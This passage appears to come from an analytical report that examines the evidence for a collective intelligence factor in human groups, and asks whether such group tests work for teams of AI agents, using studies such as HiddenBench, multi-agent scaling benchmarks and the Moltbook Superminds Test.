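A useful test battery has to predict performance on tasks outside the battery. Across nine results from eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on criterion tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 0.10 to 0.40. At a correlation of 0.26, the team with the higher *c* score in a randomly chosen pair would do better on the criterion task about 58 percent of the time.

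The results behind this average vary widely. The table also gives the correlation between members' average IQ and the same outcome where researchers measured it.

| Outcome | Groups | *c* | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers against a computer | 40 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Architectural design | 152 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Rise in earnings over ten rounds of the minimum effort game | 98 | 0.58 | |
| Ranking equipment for survival on the moon | 29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
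| Student project, rated by other students | 116 | 0.25 | |
| Improvement over four exams in six weeks | 59 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| The same, after allowing for individual improvement | 59 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Presentation of a business plan for a course | 115 | 0.11 | |
| Change in how *League of Legends* teams learn from errors | 248 | −0.15 | |

Chance explains only about 13 percent of the variation between these results. The rest presumably reflects real differences between the outcomes, the groups or the methods, so the true correlation between *c* and a new criterion task could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. An insurer would need a study of claims teams before relying on the average correlation.

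The first four outcomes in the table come from the laboratory, and their correlations with *c* average 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the other five, which come from courses and from play outside the laboratory. With nine results, this difference could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if *c* partly measures how well a group handles short assigned tasks, possibly on the same day.

The highest figure, 0.58, is also doubtful. Rowe and colleagues calculated it as the square root of a share of variance from an analysis that included team size and each group's initial earnings, so some of the variance those variables explained may have been attributed to *c*. Without that result, the average falls to about 0.2.

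Small samples make all this harder to judge. A researcher needs about 115 groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, and only four of the 19 samples in the review had that many. The authorship problem also applies here, because Woolley and her colleagues produced every result in the table except the one from the moon task.

That exception comes from the 29 Australian groups, who ranked 15 items, such as matches and a star map, by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the moon. The groups did this about five minutes after the battery, so they were in roughly the same mood for both. Even so, their total battery score correlated with their result on the moon task at only 0.11. The true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, so a moderate link is still possible.

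Rowe, Hattie and Munro then asked the students for their marks on real group assignments at university, and 30 of them sent some. The marks correlated at 0.47 with the score of the student's laboratory group and at 0.40 with the student's own IQ, both statistically significant in a one-sided test. With only 30 students, the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, and the sample is too small to show that the two correlations differ. Rowe, Hattie and Munro acknowledge that students with good marks may have been more likely to send them.

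It is also unclear what we can learn about groups from the 0.47 result. The assignments came from the students' own courses, where they had presumably worked with people outside their laboratory group. If Ines's laboratory group scores well and she later gets a good mark with two different partners, the simplest explanation is that Ines is good at this sort of work. The result supports using tests to predict academic group work, but it doesn't show that a particular group has an ability that carries over from one task to the next.

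### Comparing *c* with members' intelligence

In the same review, members' average IQ correlated with performance on criterion tasks at 0.06 (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.20), compared with 0.26 for *c*. The comparison is uneven for several reasons, so the higher correlation for *c* is not clear evidence that group testing predicts performance better.

The two averages come from different sets of studies, with eight samples for *c* and five for IQ. One of those five, Barlow and Dennis's, has no figure for *c*. Only four samples have both measures for the same outcome. In three of them *c* predicted better, and in the fourth, the moon task, IQ did.

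Researchers also measured IQ less thoroughly than *c*. A *c* score is usually based on five or more tasks that the group did together. The IQ scores came from brief tests, and in the checkers experiment from half of a standard matrix test. A measure with fewer questions contains more error, which lowers its correlation with other measures. The group battery also resembles the criterion task more closely than an IQ test does, because the same people do both together.

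Averaging loses information as well. Rowe and colleagues give the example of two groups with an average IQ of 115. In one, the members score 114, 115 and 116, and in the other they score 100, 115 and 130. If a problem needs one person who can see the answer, the second group should do better, but their averages are the same. (Woolley and colleagues did also try the best member's score in 2010, and it predicted no better than the average.)

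The figure of 0.06 is lower than earlier research found. Three meta-analyses of IQ and group performance give a combined average of 0.28, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.30. On those figures, an employer could expect to learn about as much by testing people individually as by testing the group. Those studies used other tasks and other groups, so this comparison is no fairer than the first. To settle the question, researchers would have to give several hundred groups equally thorough tests of both kinds and compare how well each predicts the same outcomes.

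Ratings of teamwork are another alternative to a group test. Jeffery LePine and colleagues combined 138 studies of how teams plan, coordinate and manage relations among members, and extracted a single factor for the quality of teamwork. It correlated with team performance at 0.27, though supervisors or members had also rated the performance in some of those studies, which could have raised the figure. Still, the result means that a general factor in group research need not be a factor of intelligence, and that a group test is not obviously better than rating how well a team works together.

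### *League of Legends* teams

The most direct link between a test battery and an activity that groups choose for themselves comes from *League of Legends*, an online game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. In a 2017 study, Young Ji Kim, David Engel and colleagues, including Woolley and Malone, gave 248 teams of North American players a battery of 11 tasks. According to Janssens and colleagues, *c* predicted how well the teams later did in the game. Teams whose members were more socially perceptive also had higher *c* scores, as in the earlier experiments.

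This study avoids several weaknesses of the others. It has the largest single sample in the review, the outcome came after the test session, and the players had their own reasons for wanting to win. The game determines who wins, so the researchers had no role in the scoring.

But the game shares many features with a test battery, including fixed rules and a definite result. The study is good evidence that a group's score on one kind of structured task predicts its performance on another that the group chose for itself. It is weaker evidence that the score predicts how well a group does work it has to organise from scratch.

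Rowe and colleagues' review lists a correlation of −0.15 for the same study because it uses a different outcome. Kim and colleagues gave teams a questionnaire about how they find and correct their errors, at the start and again six months later, and the review used the change in scores. Teams that were already good at learning from their errors had little room to improve, so teams with high *c* scores could win more and still show less change. The choice of outcome affects the average correlation between *c* and criterion tasks, which is 0.26 across nine results and would be about 0.31 without this one.

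### Prediction without a single ability

A battery can predict performance without measuring a general ability, although much of the literature treats the two questions as one. It may predict better when its tasks have little in common. Suppose good claims work depends on careful reading and on passing files between colleagues without losing anything, and that these two skills are unrelated. If a test of each skill correlates with the quality of the team's claims at 0.3, the total of the two tests will correlate with it at (0.3 + 0.3) / √2 = 0.42, even though the tests share no general factor. If the two tests had instead measured nearly the same thing and correlated with each other at 0.8, their total would have correlated with quality at only 0.6 / √3.6 = 0.32.

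A test can also yield a general factor without predicting performance. The four bored groups described earlier produced a general factor with no underlying ability behind it, and if they were bored only that day, their scores would not predict their performance the following month.

We can therefore assess whether the tests predict performance without settling the argument about factors. Batteries like those of Woolley and colleagues predict performance modestly on average, but their predictive value varies greatly between outcomes and needs confirmation by other researchers. It is still unclear whether the scores reflect one group ability, several, or mostly the members' own intelligence, and the 0.26 is compatible with all three.

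An insurer could accept that uncertainty for some purposes. Woolley and colleagues have suggested that companies might test their teams, give important assignments to those that score well, and coach those that score badly or change their members. The insurer needs only a score that predicts performance to decide which team gets a difficult claim, but it has to know why a weak team scored low to improve it. Coaching three people to share the talking more evenly will achieve little if they scored badly because none of them could solve the puzzles.

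## Whether the tests carry over to small teams of AI agents

The insurer might also give some of its claims to a team of AI agents, and would then want to know whether a test for human groups works on such a team. In some ways the test works better on agents than on people. The program that runs the team calls on each agent in turn, so every agent takes part, whereas an agent on Moltbook can ignore a problem. A researcher can also run the same team a hundred times, clear its memory after each run, and replace one member while keeping the rest. But the members are often copies of one language model, which makes it harder to tell what the team adds to its members' individual abilities and to find enough different teams to compare.

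### Early tests of machine groups

Computer scientists were designing tests for groups of machines before conversational language models existed. In his master's thesis, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) asked whether a group of machines could be much more intelligent than its most intelligent member, and whether working together could make the group less intelligent. Each of his agents had a level of ability rather than real skills, and a formula combined that level with a problem's difficulty to give the agent's chance of solving it. The agents voted on answers and had to divide themselves among several problems. A few years later, Nader Chmait and colleagues scored groups of artificial agents by their average reward across a range of test environments.

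An average reward makes groups easy to compare, but it can be high because the agents help one another or because each is good at the task alone. Halmes's agents also couldn't explain their answers, so an agent with the right answer had no way to persuade the others.

### Hidden profiles

Language-model agents can explain themselves, so researchers can test whether a team uses what its members know. One such test is the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 for groups of people. All the members share some facts that point to a wrong answer. Each member also gets information that nobody else has, and the right answer becomes clear only when they combine it. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

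In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to teams of language-model agents. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose an evacuation site after heavy rain.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City is across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies |
| Everyone | East Town is through a tunnel, and offers shelter and volunteers |
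| Everyone | North Hill has a usable school without much privacy. A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

From the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Agent 1's fact gives no reason to avoid the bridge until agent 2 mentions the dam. Together, the two facts show that the bridge will flood. Agents 3 and 4 can work out together that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves the driveway to North Hill.

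Pooling separate votes doesn't help with a hidden profile, because every member starts out leaning towards a wrong answer. If each of four agents independently had a 10 percent chance of choosing correctly, at least three would do so only 0.4 percent of the time. A team that succeeds regularly must be exchanging information. The task is therefore a cleaner test of interaction than a matrix puzzle, which a nominal group can solve very well.

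The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents working alone were right at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 percent of the time when given only one member's share of the facts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running each task ten times per model. The score was the share of agents that chose the right answer.

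After discussion, the agents were right 30.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1 percent in teams and 98.1 percent alone with all the facts. Discussion made almost no difference to OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano.

This 50-point gap is compatible with strong synergy, because the single agent with all the facts was not a member of any team. On the three tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado wrote themselves, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8 percent of the time before discussion and 23.3 percent afterwards. Even if no two members of a team were ever right together before discussion, at least one of the four would have been right in only about 3 percent of sessions. The teams therefore did much better than their best members but still failed to use most of what they knew.

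People also fail to use all the information their group has in these tasks. In groups of four, they were right 12.5 percent of the time before a 15-minute chat and 38.5 percent afterwards, compared with 60.4 percent when they had all the facts from the start. Their score after the chat was about 64 percent of their score with all the facts, and the equivalent figure for GPT-4.1 agents on the same three tasks was 32 percent. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler hidden profile in which groups of three chose between job candidates. All three members picked the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups that had no help.

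### What the low scores measure

The agents could usually reason from the facts once they had them. Li, Naito and Shirado showed this by changing the rules of discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Rules of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents share one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80% | 73% |
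| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 93% | 98% |

The same four GPT-4.1 agents scored 4 percent under one set of rules and 80 percent under another, which didn't tell them that their information differed. The 4 percent therefore mostly reflects the tester's rules rather than the ability of a GPT-4.1 team. Those rules also limited each message to one or two sentences, which does little to encourage agents to report everything they know. The speaking order was fixed as well, and *Consilience* (2026) criticises such an order because it can't adapt as a discussion develops.

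The gains in the table may be somewhat inflated. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55 percent in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks but only 17 percent on these 18, an unusually low starting point. Even so, the improvement is very large for both models. Groups of people can also do better with structure. In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues gave some groups a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The model wasn't given the right answer, yet the share of groups that chose correctly rose from 33 to 57 percent.

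Under this scoring, a team can also share most of its information and still get most answers wrong. GPT-4.1's instructions for generating tasks required that removing any one private fact should leave the answer uncertain. If each of four agents independently mentions its fact in three out of four discussions, all four facts come up in only 32 percent of discussions (0.75⁴). With seven agents, the figure is 13 percent.

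This arithmetic may also partly explain why discussion helped larger teams less. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that failures get worse as groups grow. But the larger teams did different tasks, and each team size above four had only five tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the drop.

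### What a fair baseline has to match

In most work, the evidence isn't already divided up, so an insurer could give the whole file to one agent. A team is then worth having only if it does better than the insurer could without one.

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time. If five such agents work separately and make independent errors, a majority vote is right with probability

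10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The vote is therefore right about 68 percent of the time without any interaction. If the five agents are copies that make identical errors, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single agent. Real copies fall somewhere in between. If they behave identically on half the questions and independently on the other half, the vote will be right about 64 percent of the time.

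A team that discusses the questions and scores 66 percent has beaten its average member, whether the agents are independent or identical. Its score is lower than a vote among independent agents would produce, but higher than a vote among identical ones would. A researcher can't tell in advance which comparison applies, so she has to run the five agents separately and count their votes. Riedl's guessing game, in which the agents failed if they all reasoned alike, illustrates that copies of a model can be very far from independent.

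The best member is a poor baseline for a team of copies, because the copies have the same underlying ability and their scores differ only by luck. If five copies each answer 20 questions with independent errors and an expected score of 12, the top score will average between 14 and 15. A researcher who picks the top scorer afterwards and compares the team with it therefore sets the baseline too high. She should choose the best agent on one set of questions and compare it with the team on another.

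A fair baseline also needs the same model, facts and tools as the team, and equally careful instructions. It needs the same total computation too, because a language model often does better if it can reason for longer. Researchers usually measure computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Counting tokens is less simple than it sounds, because agents in a discussion keep rereading it. If a team takes *n* turns, writes *t* tokens in each, and reads the whole discussion before every turn, it writes *nt* tokens and reads

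*t* × (0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *t* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With 40 turns of 50 tokens, the team writes 2,000 tokens and reads 39,000. The single agent's limit could be 2,000 tokens or 41,000, depending on whether the researcher counts reading. Counting only written tokens favors the team. Either way, she should test the single agent both on one long attempt and on several separate attempts followed by a vote, with the same total limit for each. If the team beats both, interaction probably helped.

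Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect that it often won't. Suppose one agent reads the evidence *X* and sends a message *M* about it to another agent, which has to find the answer *Y*. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence did:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*).

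A single agent that makes perfect use of all the evidence has at least as much information as a team that passes messages. Real agents don't make perfect use of long documents, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent handles its material badly or when the team gets more computation. In their experiments on questions that require several facts in sequence, single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument doesn't apply to hidden profiles, where no single member has all the evidence.

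### Which tasks gained and which lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a much broader comparison. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements and tested them on six benchmarks, for 260 configurations in all. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- *Independent* agents worked separately, and the program joined their answers together.
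- *Centralised* agents reported to an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results.
- *Decentralised* agents debated with one another.
- *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and also let the members talk among themselves.

The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best and worst kind of team on each benchmark.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
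|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Typing commands to run a computer | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

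Only financial analysis clearly improved, and planning got much worse with every kind of team. On the other benchmarks, scores changed by less than four percentage points with the best kind of team, and two of those benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the work divides. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the object. The teams split these steps among different agents and used up their budget on messages about the steps.

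Interaction may not have caused most of the gain in financial analysis. Members of the independent teams never communicated, yet these teams' success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the single agent's, and the maximum gain was 28. Covering more material in parallel may have mattered more than discussing it. The program joined the independent teams' answers without choosing between them, so these teams are not a majority-vote baseline, and a vote might have done better.

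It is also unclear whether teams and single agents used equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues say that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of about 4,800 per trial. But they also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, which had nearly the same success rate. The units can't be literal, but the ratio implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation might explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but it can't explain why teams did worse at planning.

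Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and to hurt if it succeeds more often. The figure comes from dividing one estimated coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236. The first could easily be zero, so the threshold is very imprecise.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with another language model playing the customer. They compared one agent with a team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database, and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times the number of tokens that was enough for the single agent in three quarters of its conversations.

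The team did worse in 12 of the 13 main comparisons and tied in the other. Across the 12 comparisons that Yang and Shi used for their main estimate, it was 28 percentage points behind on average, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 44. The rule clearly predicted a gain in two comparisons, where single agents succeeded about a third of the time, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in the three comparisons with the weakest single agents, the team at best matched them while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

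But this team had a serious handicap. The orchestrator planned changes to the database without seeing descriptions of the tools for making them, and only about a quarter of its orders went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a partial fix that raised the figure to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with it. Using a different model to play the simulated customer also turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The study is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

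Yang and Shi also identify a bias in tests of such a rule. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so if the single agent was lucky, the gain looks too small. Gains will then appear to shrink as single agents get better, even if the two are unrelated. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in single agents' scores, for example, the slope of gain against single-agent score will be −0.2 when it should be zero. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other two kinds of customer service, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to show whether gains really shrink as models improve.

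Other studies have used the nominal-group baseline. Yang and Shi cite work from 2024 in which taking the most common of several separate answers often beat debate between agents on the same token budget. They also cite a 2026 study in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a pool of five separate answers, at up to ten times the cost. A set of very hard mathematics questions was an exception.

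Overall, the evidence favours a single agent, or a vote among separate attempts, when one agent can hold all the material and the steps depend on one another. The case for teams is stronger when agents can do parts of the work at the same time, or when different agents hold different information.

### Why a *c* factor is hard to estimate

These studies were designed to compare teams with single agents, so they don't show whether AI teams have a *c* factor. To look for one, a researcher would have to give many different teams the same test battery.

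Giving the tests to small teams of AI agents would probably yield a general factor, but it might have little to do with teamwork. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 single models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated and yielded a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, teams built on them will tend to be too. This is the same as Bates and Gupta's argument about clever members, except that the members of an AI team may all be the same model.

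HiddenBench offers some evidence that team performance is separate from individual ability, since models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well together. But most of the models scored above 80 percent alone with all the facts, and it is hard to see any relationship between individual and team scores across such a narrow range. On the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, more capable models tended to do better under every arrangement.

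Counting teams also overstates the sample size. Suppose a researcher tests 200 teams, 40 on each of five models, and the choice of model explains 80 percent of the variance in their scores. A standard formula divides the number of teams by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of teams per model and ρ is the share of variance that the model explains. This gives 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.8), or about 6. The 200 teams would therefore provide roughly as much information as six unrelated ones, far fewer than the 40 groups of strangers in the checkers experiment.

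Even different models may be slight variations on one another, so a researcher may have to discard many apparently separate cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website. They removed near-duplicates in stages, along with models that had since disappeared from the site, and were left with 591. The results were similar in their larger samples, so the near-duplicates didn't threaten their conclusion.

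Models also become unavailable before researchers have finished with them. Of the models Ilić and Gignac kept after their first round of removals, 264 were gone from the website three months later. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 during Kim and colleagues' study, so it is missing from two of the six benchmarks. Yang and Shi lost access to one version of a small model before they had tested it on every task. This makes predictive validity hard to check, because testing whether a team's score in January predicts its work in June requires the same team to exist in June. Researchers can save their own copy of a model only if its developer releases the files.

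Leaked answers could also produce a convincing but spurious general factor, because models learn from internet text that may include the test questions and answers. Suppose two tasks have nothing in common, but a fifth of the teams use models trained on the answers to both and therefore score two standard deviations higher on each. The two tasks will then correlate at 0.64 / 1.64, or about 0.39, by the same arithmetic as for the bored groups.

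Hidden profiles partly guard against agents already knowing the answer. An agent that has seen only its own share of the facts should usually choose wrongly, so a high score before discussion would be a warning sign. In HiddenBench, scores before discussion were between 8 and 22 percent. But the tasks are now public, and future models may learn from them.

A researcher could reduce these problems by writing new questions, saving copies of the models, and arranging each model into several kinds of team. Subtracting each model's average from its teams' scores would then leave the differences due to how the agents worked together. But the researcher would still be choosing which arrangements to include. Human groups come from a population of people, whereas the range of AI teams depends on what someone decides to build, so a few badly designed teams could create a factor by failing at everything.

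Kim and colleagues' averages show how this could happen. Independent teams came last among the four kinds on five of the six benchmarks, which alone would make scores on different tasks correlate. Among the three kinds whose members communicated, centralised teams did best at financial analysis, decentralised teams at web search and office tasks, and hybrid teams at planning and fixing software.

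## Whether a test can measure a population that need not answer

Agents on Moltbook can ignore a task, unlike members of an assigned team. Li and colleagues tested the site's agents by posting problems there and waiting for replies. In April 2026, they concluded from this Superminds Test that Moltbook showed a "stark absence of collective intelligence".

### Probing agents and three levels of task

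Li and colleagues ran the test through probing agents, accounts they controlled that posted on the site like any others. They chose each problem and its correct answer in advance, then left the regular agents, run by other people, free to respond or not. The tasks have three levels, and each lower level removes a source of difficulty from the one above.

Their standard for collective intelligence is strong synergy. For a task *x*, let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be how well agent *i* does alone and *g* how well the society does. The society shows collective intelligence if

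*g* > maxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*),

which means that it does better than its best member. Li and colleagues couldn't test every member alone. They used two language models instead, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, which they describe as the most capable and most common models behind OpenClaw agents.

The top level is joint reasoning. Li and colleagues used a probing agent to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions that no single model could answer reliably at the time. One is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. They scored the comments in two ways. Best-comment accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one comment gives the right answer. Joint accuracy is the share for which the comments together give it, even if each supplies only a part.

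The middle level is information synthesis. A probing agent posts a school arithmetic problem without the numbers, and other probing agents add the numbers in separate comments. For example, one post asks how many points a basketball player named Ara scored over four years. In the comments, probing agents add that she has been on the team for four years, plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game, so the answer is 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. The test score is the share of regular agents' replies that are correct.

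The lowest level is basic interaction, which Li and colleagues tested with a counting game. The post gives a starting number and a rule, such as counting in threes, and each agent has to reply with only the next number. The score is again the share of correct replies.

Li and colleagues regard each level as a precondition for the one above. Agents must take in one another's messages before they can combine information, and they must combine information before they can reason together.

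### Taking part and succeeding

Most of the posts got no reply. The table separates the participation rate (the share of posts that at least one regular agent replied to) from success on the posts that got a reply.

| Level | Posts | Posts with replies | Participation rate | Success given a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 35 | 1.6% | 3 of 35 threads (9%) |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 10 | 9.7% | 11 of 17 replies (65%) |
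| Basic interaction | 50 | 15 | 30% | 6 of 17 replies (35%) |

At the top level, threads reached the right answer for 3 of the 2,158 questions, or 0.14 percent. When Li and colleagues put the same questions directly to single models, GPT-5.2 got 7.0 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7 percent. They describe the society's accuracy as roughly 100 times lower, which is about right for Sonnet, but the ratio for GPT-5.2 is about 50.

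Nearly all of the gap comes from low participation. The 0.14 percent is the participation rate times the success rate, 0.016 × 0.086. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the threads got 3 right, GPT-5.2 got 5 and Sonnet got 7. With so few questions, even the difference between 3 and 7 could be due to chance.

The success rates don't fit the idea that each level is a precondition for the one above. If it were, agents that replied should have done at least as well at counting, the lowest level, as at combining premises, the middle level. Instead, 6 of 17 replies were correct for counting and 11 of 17 for combining premises. This doesn't refute the idea, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Agents that attempted the tasks did well at both, with 11 of 12 replies correct for combining premises and 6 of 7 for counting, where the one failure was a reply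 in the wrong format. The counting task's lower success rate is explained by its larger number of spam and off-topic comments, 10 compared with 5.

The participation rates rise from the top level to the bottom, as Li and colleagues would expect. But the posts differed in more than difficulty. The exam questions were posted verbatim, without any request, while one counting post was titled "Counting Game – Reply with the Next Number". Agents may have answered the games more often because they were asked to.

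It is also doubtful that the two lower levels measure interaction between agents. The 15 counting posts with replies had 17 replies in total, so at least 13 of them had only one. An agent that sends the only reply has to read the post and work out the next number, but it doesn't have to read anything from another regular agent.

At the middle level, the researchers supplied all the premises, and everyone could see them. An agent that read the whole thread could solve the problem alone, unlike a member of a hidden-profile team. The correct replies show that some Moltbook agents read the comments under a post before answering, but not that the agents share what they know.

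### Checking the exam results

Li and colleagues point out that joint accuracy never exceeded best-comment accuracy. They conclude that the discussion added nothing and that their condition for collective intelligence was not met. Of the 35 questions with comments, 4 had a comment that gave the right answer, and 3 had a thread that reached it as a whole. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged both measures, and a single changed verdict would have made them equal.

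Best-comment accuracy is also a much stricter standard than the best member's score, because it credits the society with every question that anyone got right. Michaelsen's classroom groups usually beat their best member but never reached that standard. A thread could therefore fall short of best-comment accuracy and still meet Li and colleagues' condition.

They also checked whether the comments would help anyone else. They gave nine models the 35 questions, first alone and then with the comments that did not state an answer. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

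| Model | Right alone | Right with comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 4 |

Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse, but the paper's caption gives four gains, one tie and four losses. The discussion of the results leaves out the two largest losses, those of the last two Gemini models. Altogether the models got 57 answers right without the comments and 54 with them, so the comments made almost no difference to the total.

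Even the gains are uncertain. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 alone got 3 questions right and Sonnet 4.6 alone got 6, but in the main results they got 5 and 7 of the same questions right. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues ran the models twice and got different answers. If the scores in the main results are the baseline, GPT-5.2's gain from the comments disappears and Sonnet 4.6's shrinks to one question.

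The low value of the comments is easier to accept, because most of them didn't engage with the questions. GPT-5 mini rated 76.5 percent of the 111 comments as superficial or irrelevant, and only 4 as containing reasoning that led to the right answer. At least one comment was useful. GPT-5.1 corrected its answer about the shape of a transformed sphere after reading a comment about how squaring the coordinates distorts shapes.

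The table also shows a problem with the choice of best member. Li and colleagues treat GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 as an upper limit on what any one agent on Moltbook could do, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 of the 35 questions right, more than twice as many as either. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet. A higher limit would make the society look worse, so the error doesn't weaken their conclusion. But anyone repeating the test needs a stronger baseline, especially as agents on Moltbook have since begun to use newer models. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, were already running agents there on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring.

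A more serious problem is that the single models had to answer, while the society could ignore the questions. A fair baseline would give both the same choice. Suppose Li and colleagues had measured each Moltbook agent as they measured the society, by counting how many of the 2,158 posted questions it answered correctly. If three different agents were behind the three successful threads, the best agent would have scored 1 and the society 3, so the society would have beaten its best member and met the formal condition for collective intelligence. This would be unconvincing, but it shows how much the result depends on comparing models that had to answer with a population that did not.

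### Are unanswered posts normal on Moltbook?

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that something was wrong with their own posts, and also examined ordinary activity on the site. They used posts that members of the same team had collected for an earlier study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), and measured the depth of the threads. A single round of replies counts as a depth of 1, and a reply to a reply adds another level.

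The average depth stayed close to 1 however popular the post was. Posts with eight or more upvotes attracted up to 9.8 different repliers on average, but nearly all of them replied only once. GPT-5 mini also rated the replies from 0 for spam to 5 for deep engagement, and most scored 2 or less at every level of popularity. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse and shallow interaction is a general feature of the site. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers some support for this conclusion, as it describes the site's early activity as partly "low-engagement posting".

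The average thread depths that Li and colleagues report are good evidence that conversations on Moltbook are shallow, but poor evidence that ordinary posts go unanswered as often as the probes did. Some of these averages are as low as 0.8, which is possible only if they counted posts without replies as having a depth of 0. If 98 percent of ordinary posts had no replies, the average would be close to 0, unless the few remaining threads were about 50 levels deep. So most ordinary posts in this sample probably got at least one reply.

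The exam questions also appear to have drawn fewer comments than other posts on the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, or about five comments per post. The exam questions drew 111 comments, or about one for every 19 posts. The site-wide average can overstate how many comments a typical post receives, because a few posts receive very many. *MoltGraph* (2026) describes an account whose three posts averaged more than 1,000 comments each.

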